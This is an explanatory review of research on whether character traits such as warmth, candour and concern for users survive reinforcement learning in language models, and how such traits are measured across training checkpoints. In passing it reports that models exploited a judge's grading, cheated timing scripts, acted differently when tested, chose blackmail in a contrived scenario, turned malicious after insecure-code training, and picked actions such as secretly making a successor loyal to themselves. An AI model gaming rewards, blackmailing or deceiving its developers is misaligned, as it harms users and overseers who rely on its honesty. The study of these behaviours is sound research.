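# Tracking whether character traits survive reinforcement learning in language models

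## What would it mean for a model to keep a trait through reinforcement learning?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers turn it into a chatbot or coding agent through several further rounds of training. Over the course of its training, the model acquires traits, which are stable tendencies in behaviour across many situations, such as concern for the user's welfare, warmth or candour. Some traits come from the human writing the model first trained on, and developers add others deliberately, using example conversations. The final round is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The score may have nothing to do with kindness or honesty, so researchers test models before, during and after this round to see whether the earlier traits survive.

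People disagree about whether a model's care for others would survive reinforcement learning. Some hope that a model which learned to write by imitating humans has picked up a little of their care for one another, and that later training will build on it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a reason for this hope in *The Persona Selection Model*, which is that training probably tends to adapt mechanisms a network already has rather than grow new ones, much as evolution adapted the vertebrate forelimb. Others expect the care to wear away. According to the essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), systems that imitate people are not ruthless because people mostly are not, whereas a search for whatever actions bring about an outcome is ruthless by default. The writer attributes the abilities of today's language models almost entirely to imitation, so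 the prediction is about what would happen if outcome-seeking became dominant. A small experiment gives this view some support. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to train a model to maximise its own payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and it also became more selfish on unrelated tests, such as dividing a sum of money with another player.

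### The training sequence

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, follows the usual order of training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from sources such as web text and scientific papers, then midtraining on 100 billion tokens selected for code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then a shorter stage on long documents. "Midtraining" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically smaller than the one before it and larger than the one after.

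Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any text but has had no dedicated training as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example replies. In preference optimisation, it learns to favour the better of two replies; Olmo's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO). The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where each attempt is scored automatically, for example by whether the answer is correct or a test passes. Training the largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days, including roughly nine for post-training.

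A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved at one point during training. Most developers release only the finished model, but the Olmo team published checkpoints from every stage, so anyone can give the same prompts to the model before and after reinforcement learning.

A common method for the final stage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes several replies, and some scoring process, called the grader, gives each one a number. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to how many standard deviations they are from the average. If two of eight attempts at a coding problem pass the tests, each passing attempt gets a value of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight pass or all fail, the group provides no training signal,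 as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, apart from a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Every token in a reply receives the same value, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), so training reinforces a kind sentence in a passing reply as much as the line of code that fixed the bug.

A reward that ignores character can still change it. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) gives the mathematics for an idealised case. At the optimum, training multiplies the probability of every correct attempt by e^(1/β), where β sets the strength of the drift penalty, and leaves incorrect attempts unchanged before rescaling. The probability of a style of reply with success rate c is therefore multiplied by 1 + c(e^(1/β) − 1) before rescaling. Suppose half of a model's replies to some problem are warm and half curt, and that the warm ones succeed 40% of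 the time and the curt ones 50%. With a very weak penalty, the warm share falls to 44%. If the success rates were equal, it would stay at half. On this account, outcome-based training weakens a trait only where replies with the trait fail more often than replies without it, though a real run, with finite samples and a model that changes during training, may not reach the optimum.

### Default, capacity and reason

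Suppose a user tells a coding agent that a script has deleted their thesis folder and that they can't stop crying. Before reinforcement learning, the agent usually writes something kind, tells the user to stop saving files to that disk, and starts recovering the files. A researcher who reports that this concern for the user is "still there" afterwards could mean several things.

A report that an agent stayed kind through reinforcement learning may be about its default behaviour, meaning that it still comforts a distressed user without being asked to be kind. The trait level, an average trait score over replies to a fixed set of prompts, measures this. The report may instead be about capacity. In that case, the model can still represent the user's distress internally, and can write a caring reply when instructed to or when a researcher steers its internal activations along a persona vector,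 a direction associated with the trait. Or the report may be about the reason for the behaviour, and claim that the agent comforts the user even where it expects no reward for doing so. The rival explanation is reward-seeking, in which the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards guide what it does.

Any of these can hold without the other two. An agent might learn to open with a stock apology whenever a message contains the word "crying", because a grader rewarded it. Its default would look intact on the usual test prompts, but it wouldn't respond to the same despair in other words, and it would drop the apology once it learned that only the test suite counts. An agent has only the capacity if it ignores the tears and goes straight to the recovery commands, but writes a good consoling message when told to answer as a friend would.

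A model that keeps only the reason is harder to picture. Heavy training on code might leave an agent terse, so that it doesn't console users by default and does it poorly when asked. In an occasional run, though, it takes extra steps to copy the damaged disk before touching anything, to protect the user from further loss, and it does so just as often when told that extra steps lower its score. This agent must have some capacity for concern to act this way, but it has lost the ability to show concern on demand.

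A model can represent information that its default answers don't reflect. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared the answers of open models with what a simple classifier could read from their internal states. For statements with and without negation, the classifier recovered the truth with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until after post-training. When the task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers worse on average, even though the information needed to tell the two apart was readily available inside the models. These results concern judgements, not character traits, but they show that a fall in default performance is poor evidence that the underlying representation has gone.

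A model's capacity for a trait may need to be divided into an internal direction for the trait and the skill of expressing it on request. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, took directions for traits such as sycophancy and humour from early pretraining checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and found that they still steered the fully post-trained version. Yet *PerMix-RLVR* includes a case in which a model trained with RLVR, when asked to talk like a kindergartener, did so less convincingly than a model without that training. The direction can evidently outlast some of the skill. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) separates capacity from default behaviour. It aims to make a persona hard to bring out even under explicit instruction, which would be unnecessary if suppressing the default already removed the capacity.

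### Retention, relearning and imitation

Retention here means that a trait present at a named earlier checkpoint still shapes behaviour later, including where the model expects no reward for it. Matching scores at the start and end are not enough to show retention, because the trait may have disappeared midway and returned through later training, which is relearning. A relearned trait exists because of the later reward, so there is less reason to expect it to last if that reward changes.

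*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) shows how comparing only the first and last checkpoints can mislead. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution in three steps: invented documents about its rules, then example replies, then reinforcement learning with a language model as judge. The model's rate of lying on an honesty test fell after the first two steps and returned close to its original level after the third. Its scores for scientific knowledge and instruction following dropped after the documents and recovered by the end, so all three measures finished close to where they started.

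Intermediate checkpoints alone do not show whether a model kept a trait throughout training. If the model's concern for distressed users drops halfway through and then returns, training may have destroyed and rebuilt the trait, or it may have suppressed the default behavior while leaving the capacity intact. Testing the model's capacity at the low point helps distinguish these cases. If the model could still write a caring reply on request, or if an activation direction found before the drop could still steer it toward one, it would be too strong to say that the trait had vanished.

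Surface imitation is behaviour that matches the trait where it earns reward or where someone is testing, and lapses elsewhere. It can score perfectly at every checkpoint. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that acting nicely 95% of the time does not make an AI 95% nice, since many different causes could produce the same percentage. Testing with more prompts of the same kind would not distinguish between those causes. The informative results come from situations where caring does not help the agent score well, such as when a user is distressed during a task and the agent has good reason to believe that only the code counts.

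### Which starting point?

Checking whether a model has kept a trait requires an earlier checkpoint for comparison. The base model is an awkward choice because it has no single character. It writes as a bully when continuing a forum quarrel and as a grandmother when continuing a grandmother's letter. A researcher can make it play an assistant by placing sample dialogues before the user's message (one early set-up used fourteen), but its apparent warmth then depends on which dialogues the researcher chose.

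In the persona selection model described by Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Formally, the base model has a probability distribution over possible Assistants, and each training episode is evidence that shifts weight toward the characters more likely to give the trained reply. Suppose a patient character and a brusque one start with equal weight, and training reinforces a bare code fix sent to the weeping thesis writer. If the brusque character is three times as likely to send that reply, the odds become three to one in favor of the brusque character. If the prompt had contained only a failing test, both characters would have sent the same fix and the odds would not have changed.

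Unlike success rates alone, this predicts that the effect of rewarding a reply depends on what the reply implies about its writer. There is evidence for this. Models trained to slip security flaws into code went on to express a wish to harm people. The wider change did not appear when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code. The code was much the same in both cases, but only the open requests gave an innocent explanation for it.

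Researchers disagree about how much this persona-based account explains. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) describes a strong form, in which studying the base model should explain all of the post-trained model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues make a weaker claim. They accept that post-training teaches new abilities, that the Assistant varies with context, and that much heavier reinforcement learning could produce goals belonging to no persona, but they had not found the account a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which the model learns a simple mechanism that switches to whichever persona the reward favours. Each reply would then read as if a caring person had written it, but the choice of that persona would depend on the reward. The forum post *How does Reinforcement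 Learning Affect Models* is more doubtful that the account holds under strong reinforcement learning, because such training can make a model's written reasoning less readable, which would be surprising if training only selected among human-like characters.

The choice of starting point therefore changes the question. If we start from the base model, we ask whether training made caring characters more or less likely than they were in the human text, and we compare the spread of behaviour over many contexts. Training cannot have kept some traits from the base model, because they are absent from its default behaviour. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability exercise (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The model continued the text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants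 of the test, the pretrained model it came from typically split about evenly between the two.

The SFT checkpoint has a default character to compare with, so a fall in a trait's score during reinforcement learning means that the trait has weakened. However, starting from this checkpoint leaves the trait's origin unclear. Developers use fine-tuning to shape personality deliberately, a practice known as character training, and Lambert notes in *Crafting Model Character and Products* that the same methods can instil any trait, good or bad. Concern for others that survives reinforcement learning may therefore come from a company's fine-tuning examples rather than from the human text that people hope passes on some human kindness. Olmo 3's base model doesn't purely reflect that text either, because its midtraining mix already contains instructions and worked reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues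 also trained a variant, RL-Zero, by reinforcement learning straight from the base model. Comparing the two shows how outcome-based training changes the base model's range of characters when fine-tuning hasn't first selected one.

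## How is a trait scored by repeating the same behavioural tests at every checkpoint?

After choosing a starting checkpoint, a researcher can track a trait by giving every later checkpoint the same test and plotting the scores. The plot is informative only if the model is the only thing that changed between tests, and if the score measures the trait itself rather than something that usually accompanies it.

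### Building the test

Scoring a trait starts with a definition precise enough that two people reading the same reply would agree on whether it shows the trait. "Concern for the user" is too vague. For the coding agent whose user has lost a thesis folder, a workable definition might be that the reply acknowledges the user's distress and puts saving the files first. A rubric then assigns points for meeting the definition and gives examples of replies that earn them and replies that fall just short.

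The researcher then fixes the prompts and keeps them out of training. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models on friendlier rewrites of ordinary chatbot replies. To track warmth during training, they saved the four open-weight models at eight points, from halfway through the first pass over the data to the end of the tenth. Each saved copy answered the same 1,500 prompts, split evenly among six kinds of request, such as factual questions, advice and creative writing. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes and then levelled off.

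Sampling settings also have to stay fixed, including the system prompt, the length limit and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the development of an open-weight model for coding and agentic work, shows how much reasoning effort can matter. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave wrong answers at high effort to 41% of the test questions it declined to answer at low effort, compared with 12% afterwards. Anyone who tested one checkpoint at low effort and the next at high effort could mistake the effect of the setting for a loss of candour.

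The researcher samples several replies to each prompt, because a single reply can't show whether a model consoles the user every time or only six times in ten. Before scoring, the researcher shuffles the replies and removes any sign of which checkpoint produced them. Another language model, the judge, usually scores them against the rubric.

Automated judges need to be checked against human ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o to score answers for accuracy, and compared its scores with human annotations of 470 outputs. For warmth they used a formula called SocioT Warmth, which uses GPT-2, a small, old language model, to calculate how much more likely a text is to follow words like "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, tried this formula on pairs of replies that people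 had rated for empathy. It picked the same reply as the people 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o and 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The formula may still detect a large change of style, since human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer than the originals. But many of the pairs in the later study differed only subtly in empathy, and even the language-model judges were less reliable on those. Neighbouring checkpoints in a reinforcement learning run probably differ subtly too, so the researcher should check the judge on replies that are about as similar as those it will compare.

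### Tone, candour and costly choices

A judge that scores "warmth" or "care" may be responding to different behaviours. The agent might tell the thesis writer how sorry it is (tone), tell them that the files may be gone for good because they kept saving to the disk (candour), or copy the damaged disk first even though this lowers its own score (sacrifice). An agent can do any one of these without the others, so each needs its own prompts and its own line on the plot.

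The warmth-training study is the best-known evidence that tone and candour can move in opposite directions. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve every fact when it rewrote the training replies, but the warm models still made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points, which a plot of warmth alone would not have shown. The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. In the study's illustration, a dejected user says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

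Some simple explanations for the gap don't fit. The warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but the gap was still 7.0 points after the researchers adjusted for length. They also trained models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the *Nature* version, extends this cold control from two models to three and has a more cautious title.

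Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth was the cause. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on a larger set of conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. On the test of common falsehoods, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74% to 65% with both versions. A DeepSeek model lost 27 points on school mathematics after training on the original replies and 23 after training on the warm ones. They say the scores fell because the training data, made up of long chats, was too unlike the tests.

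The two controls gave conflicting results, perhaps partly because of model size. The cold control used Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o, and the only model in the warmth study to lose general knowledge was the smallest, with 8 billion parameters. The evidence that a warm style itself lowers accuracy somewhat still looks fairly good for larger models, but in small models a fall in candour after warmth training may just be damage that any further training could cause.

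Both studies relied mainly on fine-tuning, so they provide little direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues did one reinforcement learning run, rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for empathy. Empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty under pressure fell. One run of one model is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the warmth study.

A suite that measures only sycophancy can miss a model becoming colder. *FIGS* (2026) scores sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user too readily, separately from coldness, which is failing to acknowledge feelings that deserve it. Eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A system prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy, but coldness rose significantly in seven of the eight. In the same tests, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, so a suite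 of single-message prompts would have missed nearly all of them.

Even a model that scores well for both tone and candour may behave that way only because it is rewarded for it. Reflection AI trained Beam to admit ignorance by giving 1 point for a correct answer, half a point for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. Declining therefore scores better on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%. Confident errors fell during training, and accuracy on questions the model could already answer held roughly steady. These results can't show that the model would admit ignorance where guessing scored higher. An earlier version of the reward had five levels, depending on how confident the answer was, but the judge inferred confidence from the wording and the model learned to exploit that.

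Testing whether an agent keeps up a behaviour when it is penalised for it takes two versions of the same task. In one, copying the thesis writer's disk carries no penalty. In the other, the instructions say that extra steps reduce the agent's score. The difference in how often the agent copies the disk shows how far the behaviour depends on there being no penalty. The researcher can read the result from the log of the agent's commands, without relying on a judge who might be swayed by kind words. However, an agent that recognises the task as a test may still behave differently from usual.

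### Questionnaires

Asking the model about itself would take much less work than testing its behaviour. In a personality questionnaire, the model rates how accurately statements such as "I sympathise with others' feelings" describe it, on a five-point scale. Most studies use the Big Five, a standard set of broad human traits that includes agreeableness and neuroticism.

In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued pretraining Llama-3-8B on eleven mixtures of text, then gave the original and each variant a questionnaire of about 1,000 items. Average agreeableness ranged from 2.86 for the variant trained on legal text to 3.14 for one trained on mathematics and scientific papers. They attribute the higher score to the cooperative "we" of mathematical writing.

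The scores are too noisy to support that explanation. Picking among five options at random would give an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.4, and the models' agreeableness answers had standard deviations between 1.1 and 1.5. If a fifth of the items concerned agreeableness and we treat them as independent, each average has a standard error of about 0.09. We would then expect the averages of twelve equally agreeable models to spread over about 0.3 points by chance, and the observed spread was 0.28.

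Questionnaires can give steadier results with post-trained models, but the answers may not predict how the models behave. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their post-trained counterparts. The post-trained models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and most of their trait scores varied less between runs.

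The researchers then gave twelve post-trained models tasks adapted from psychology. One was a card game that measures risk-taking. Another tested whether a model would change its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing a user's opposing opinion. Only about 24% of the links between questionnaire scores and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from studies of people, about what chance would give. Prompting the models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-rated agreeableness but had little consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user.

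This comparison may have been too strict a test of the questionnaires, because broad traits predict specific behaviour only weakly in people too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked eleven models about the specific behaviour being tested, such as how they intended to respond to disagreement. Across three tasks, these answers correlated with behaviour at about 0.40, similar to the figure for people, while Big Five scores still predicted almost nothing. But the models had answered the questions and done the task in the same conversation. With separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the one for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. The models' earlier answers had apparently influenced their behaviour in the sycophancy task, so asking about a behaviour in the same conversation as the test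 may change that behaviour.

Two other studies, each covering 25 models, reached similar conclusions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into concrete scenarios, and the models' self-ratings still predicted their choices poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire designed for language models, with much the same result. On one trait close to helpfulness, self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with scores from language-model judges but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same replies, so a researcher who checked the questionnaire only against a judge would have trusted it. One possible explanation given in the study is that post-training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making them behave that way. If so, agreeableness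 scores could rise from one checkpoint to the next simply because the model has learned to describe itself more flatteringly.

### How many replies are enough?

Behavioural scores are also noisy. If a model shows the trait in 80% of 300 independent replies, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300), or 2.3 points, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 4.5 points either way. If the next checkpoint scores 75% on another 300 replies, that score has its own error, and the margin on the difference is 6.7 points. The 5-point drop could therefore easily be chance.

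To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 80% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs this many replies at each checkpoint:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

Small falls in a trait's score are worth looking for because, as Lambert notes, AI companies often adjust a model's personality in small steps that are hard to measure with standard benchmarks.

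The formula assumes that replies are independent, but replies to the same prompt usually aren't. If each prompt gets m replies with a correlation of ρ, the required number of replies is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten replies per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 1,090 replies become about 4,030, spread over some 400 prompts. At the same correlation, 300 replies from 30 prompts are worth about 81 independent ones, which gives a margin of error of nearly 9 points. For a fixed total number of replies, it is usually better to use more prompts with fewer replies each.

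Using the same prompts at both checkpoints, by contrast, cancels much of the noise, because hard prompts are hard for both. Suppose the model answers each prompt once at each checkpoint, and from the first to the second the trait disappears on 10% of prompts and appears on another 5%. The net fall is again 5 points, but about 470 prompts are now enough to detect it. The analysis has to keep each prompt's two results paired. Reflection AI does this by repeatedly resampling its test tasks, keeping both models' results on a task together and grouping repeated attempts at it.

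These calculations leave out two sources of error. If nothing has changed and a researcher compares twenty later checkpoints with the first, on average one will look significantly different by chance. Choosing the important comparisons in advance and correcting for multiple tests both help. The margins also apply only to the model from one training run. If the developer repeated the training with a different random seed, the trait might not fall at all, and testing more replies from the first run can't rule that out.

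### What makes scores hard to compare

The base model is usually the hardest checkpoint to compare with the others, because the sample dialogues in its prompt cause part of any difference in scores. Researchers can give later checkpoints the base model's prompt as well as their own, and report both scores. Han and colleagues gave their base and post-trained models the same system prompts, but the base models' more erratic answers might still reflect trouble with the questionnaire format rather than a less settled character.

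Reply length can also distort trait scores. Reflection AI found that the model it used to reward Beam's conversational replies favoured longer ones, and subtracted a length penalty to compensate. A judge with the same bias would give higher scores for concern for users when the replies had only grown longer. Length limits can make a trait seem weaker than it is. If training teaches the agent to put recovery commands first and comfort last, a 300-token limit may cut off the comfort. Adjusting scores for length helps, but it can remove part of the trait if replies are longer because they express more care.

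A score near the top or bottom of its scale has little room to move. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B resisted sycophancy in only 3.7% of cases before any further training and 3.6% after training on warm rewrites of the chats. We can infer very little from this about whether warmth made the model more sycophantic. Similarly, an agent that consoles the user in 98% of replies could become much less attentive before its yes-or-no score fell. Harder prompts help, and so does having the judge compare each reply with a fixed one written in advance. When Reflection AI had its reward model score replies one at a time, the scores bunched within about a quarter of the range, and direct comparisons worked better. But the fixed replies had to be good enough, and by the end of training, Beam's replies had become too good to compare usefully with those written by mid-sized models.

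The judge can go out of date even if nobody changes it, because the replies it scores keep changing. Reflection AI collected new human ratings every two weeks on 200 to 300 prompts, using replies from the latest checkpoints and from other companies' models. Five people rated each pair of replies, both overall and on nine attributes such as tone, clarity and correctness. With early checkpoints, "coverage" (whether the reply dealt with every part of the request) had the most influence on overall preference. As the model improved, coverage mattered less and "focus" (the absence of padding and tangents) mattered more. A plausible reason is that early replies left things out, and once they stopped doing so, people noticed the padding. A judge calibrated on the early ratings would have kept giving coverage more weight than people now did.

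The company therefore periodically recalibrated its judge by searching for instructions that brought its verdicts closer to the human ones. For the finished model, the judge predicted that people would prefer Beam's replies to those of a rival, GLM-5.2, 56.5% of the time, and human raters did so 56.3% of the time. This agreement on overall preference doesn't show that the judge scored individual attributes equally well. A single general factor of quality dominated the human ratings, so a higher tone score may partly mean that the replies had improved in other ways.

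Recalibrating the judge suits a developer who wants to know what people prefer now, but it makes a trait harder to follow over time. If the judge changes between the fourth checkpoint and the fifth, a jump in the score could come from either the model or the judge. A researcher who has kept every reply can score the old ones again with the new judge and see whether the jump disappears, which would mean it came from the judge.

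## At which stage of training do traits change, and do they survive reinforcement learning?

Researchers can find where a trait changes by running a well-controlled test on checkpoints from each stage of training. Several groups have done this, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values and later training barely changes them, while others found that reinforcement learning changes behaviour considerably, for better or worse. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what they measured and what the training rewarded.

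### How fine-tuning shifts a model's opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked opinions rather than character traits as Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters went through supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimisation. They used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, adapted from prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each question called for a judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration, rather than a fact. At every checkpoint the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each reply supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand, and agreement was 92%.

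The model's value on a topic is the average of these stance probabilities over all its replies. The study tracks changes in this value with two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in the average for one stance between two checkpoints. If the average probability of a neutral reply about immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift magnitude for neutrality is +0.38. Drift time measures how early the change happens in a training phase. It is the number of steps the model takes to come within the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest value it reaches in that phase, divided by the total number of steps.

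Fine-tuning changed opinions substantially and quickly. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, increased its neutrality on immigration by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, meaning the model came close to its peak about a quarter of the way through the first of three passes over the data. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, left neutrality almost unchanged (+0.01) and raised support for immigration by 0.15.

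These shifts matched the leanings of the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. The WildChat replies were probably neutral because they came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. People mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the effect on the models' opinions was unintended.

The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on two popular preference datasets, using DPO, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and SimPO. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate reward model, trained on the preference data, scores the replies, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting from its fine-tuned version. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference copy of the model, and it largely stops adjusting the model once the preferred reply is ahead of the rejected one by a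 set margin.

Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting drift as minimal or absent, which slightly understates some of their results. Support on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. An average over 50 questions has a standard error of at most 0.07, so a shift of 0.27 is unlikely to be chance. Drift times for this stage were mostly short, but that is weak evidence that the changes came early, because a nearly flat curve is always close to its peak. Still, most shifts were much smaller than the largest ones from fine-tuning, and DPO changed support on climate change by only 0.01.

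The proposed explanation is that the preferred and rejected replies in these datasets express similar values. Suppose that 60% of the preferred replies and 60% of the rejected replies support immigration. Training makes supportive replies more likely in some pairs and less likely in others, and the effects roughly cancel. The idealised result in *PerMix-RLVR* for styles with equal success rates follows the same logic.

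To test this explanation, the researchers had another model write two clearly opposed replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive reply was preferred, DPO raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53, and SimPO raised it by 0.15. When the opposing reply was preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, which did not become its main stance. Fine-tuning had left opposing replies rare, and DPO has a weaker effect on replies to which the reference model assigns low probability.

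PPO hardly moved the model in either direction (0.00 and −0.02), even though the replies now differed sharply in values. The drift penalty probably kept the shifts small, since weakening it allowed larger ones. Stability under PPO therefore depends partly on a setting the developer chooses, and a run with a weak penalty might preserve opinions much less well.

The same explanation suggests that these results may not carry over to warmth. According to the study, pairs in the standard datasets differ mainly in style, including length and tone. Training on such pairs does little to change a model's opinions on immigration, but it could do a lot to change its tendency to console people. If raters consistently prefer the kinder of two replies to the user who lost a thesis folder, preference optimisation should make the agent kinder without changing the political views it learned in fine-tuning.

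### Gemini with and without reinforcement learning

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal update from its interpretability team, reports a similar result for much larger models. The team fine-tuned the pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's own fine-tuning data, then compared them with the production models, which had also been through reinforcement learning and the other later stages.

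Some tests posed a dilemma in a single prompt, and an automated judge decided whether the model had made the wrong choice and whether it had realised it was being tested. Others measured how often the model answered harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones that looked harmful. In a coding task, the model had to speed up a program, and the judge looked for attempts to cheat the script that timed the program. The team also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymised user prompts, and judges looked for unwanted behaviours in the replies and the written reasoning.

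The fine-tuned and production models scored similarly throughout, which surprised the team. The team concludes that pretraining and fine-tuning together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, but warns that this may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

One reader of the post suggested that the reinforcement learning aimed at safety may have been ineffective, in which case a better-designed reward could still have changed the scores. Another asked how much pretraining contributed by itself. This can't be determined from the comparison, because it has no scores for the base models.

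The comparison also has no checkpoints during reinforcement learning, so it would not show a fall and recovery like the one Khursheed and colleagues found. None of the tests targeted warmth or concern for a distressed user. The results are fairly good evidence that Gemini's average refusal and cheating rates were about the same after reinforcement learning as after fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about whether its character stayed the same.

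A follow-up by Google DeepMind complicates the idea that such traits begin in fine-tuning. It looked at three odd tendencies of the fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash. The model often doubted that the year was 2026, often chose blackmail in a contrived scenario, and expressed negative emotions when repeatedly told it was wrong. The researchers suspected that some of this came from the "teacher", the model that writes the example replies used for fine-tuning.

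One experiment used 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data to train the Gemini 3 Flash base model several times, changing only the source of the replies. The blackmail and the confusion about dates persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the replies, but not when the replies were Olmo's originals, which came from other companies' models. Negative emotion, by contrast, dropped when the prompts changed, regardless of which model wrote the replies. It was also higher in Gemini than in an Olmo model trained on the same data, which suggests that pretraining contributed.

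Dropping the 734 prompts where one of the replies mentioned a date barely reduced the confusion, but replacing the Gemini replies to those prompts with Olmo's removed it. The same was true of blackmail and 540 prompts involving role-play. The remaining Gemini replies were apparently enough to teach the model similar behaviour for the dropped prompts, whereas the substituted replies taught it to behave differently.

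Fine-tuning can pass on a trait that the teacher model acquired through reinforcement learning, and the team notes that a behaviour is easier to transfer once a teacher has it. A newly fine-tuned model may therefore already show the effects of an earlier model's rewards, in which case further training with similar rewards would change little. This could explain some of the similarity between the two versions of Gemini, although nobody has shown that it does. Kindness that appears at the fine-tuning stage may likewise come from a teacher that learned it because a grader rewarded it.

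### Stories about good and bad AIs

Two studies gave models a tendency before post-training and then checked whether it survived. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, including a midtraining stage of 50 billion. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles and film plots. The AIs in these documents behaved well in one model's training data and badly in the other's.

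In the test, each model chose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes. In one question, an AI designing its successor could secretly make the new model loyal to itself. The researchers had based their invented documents on 2,671 of these questions. On those questions, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, the model given stories of bad AIs 51%, and the model given stories of good AIs 9%. On 1,503 other questions with no matching documents, the stories of good AIs still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, but the stories of bad AIs had no effect.

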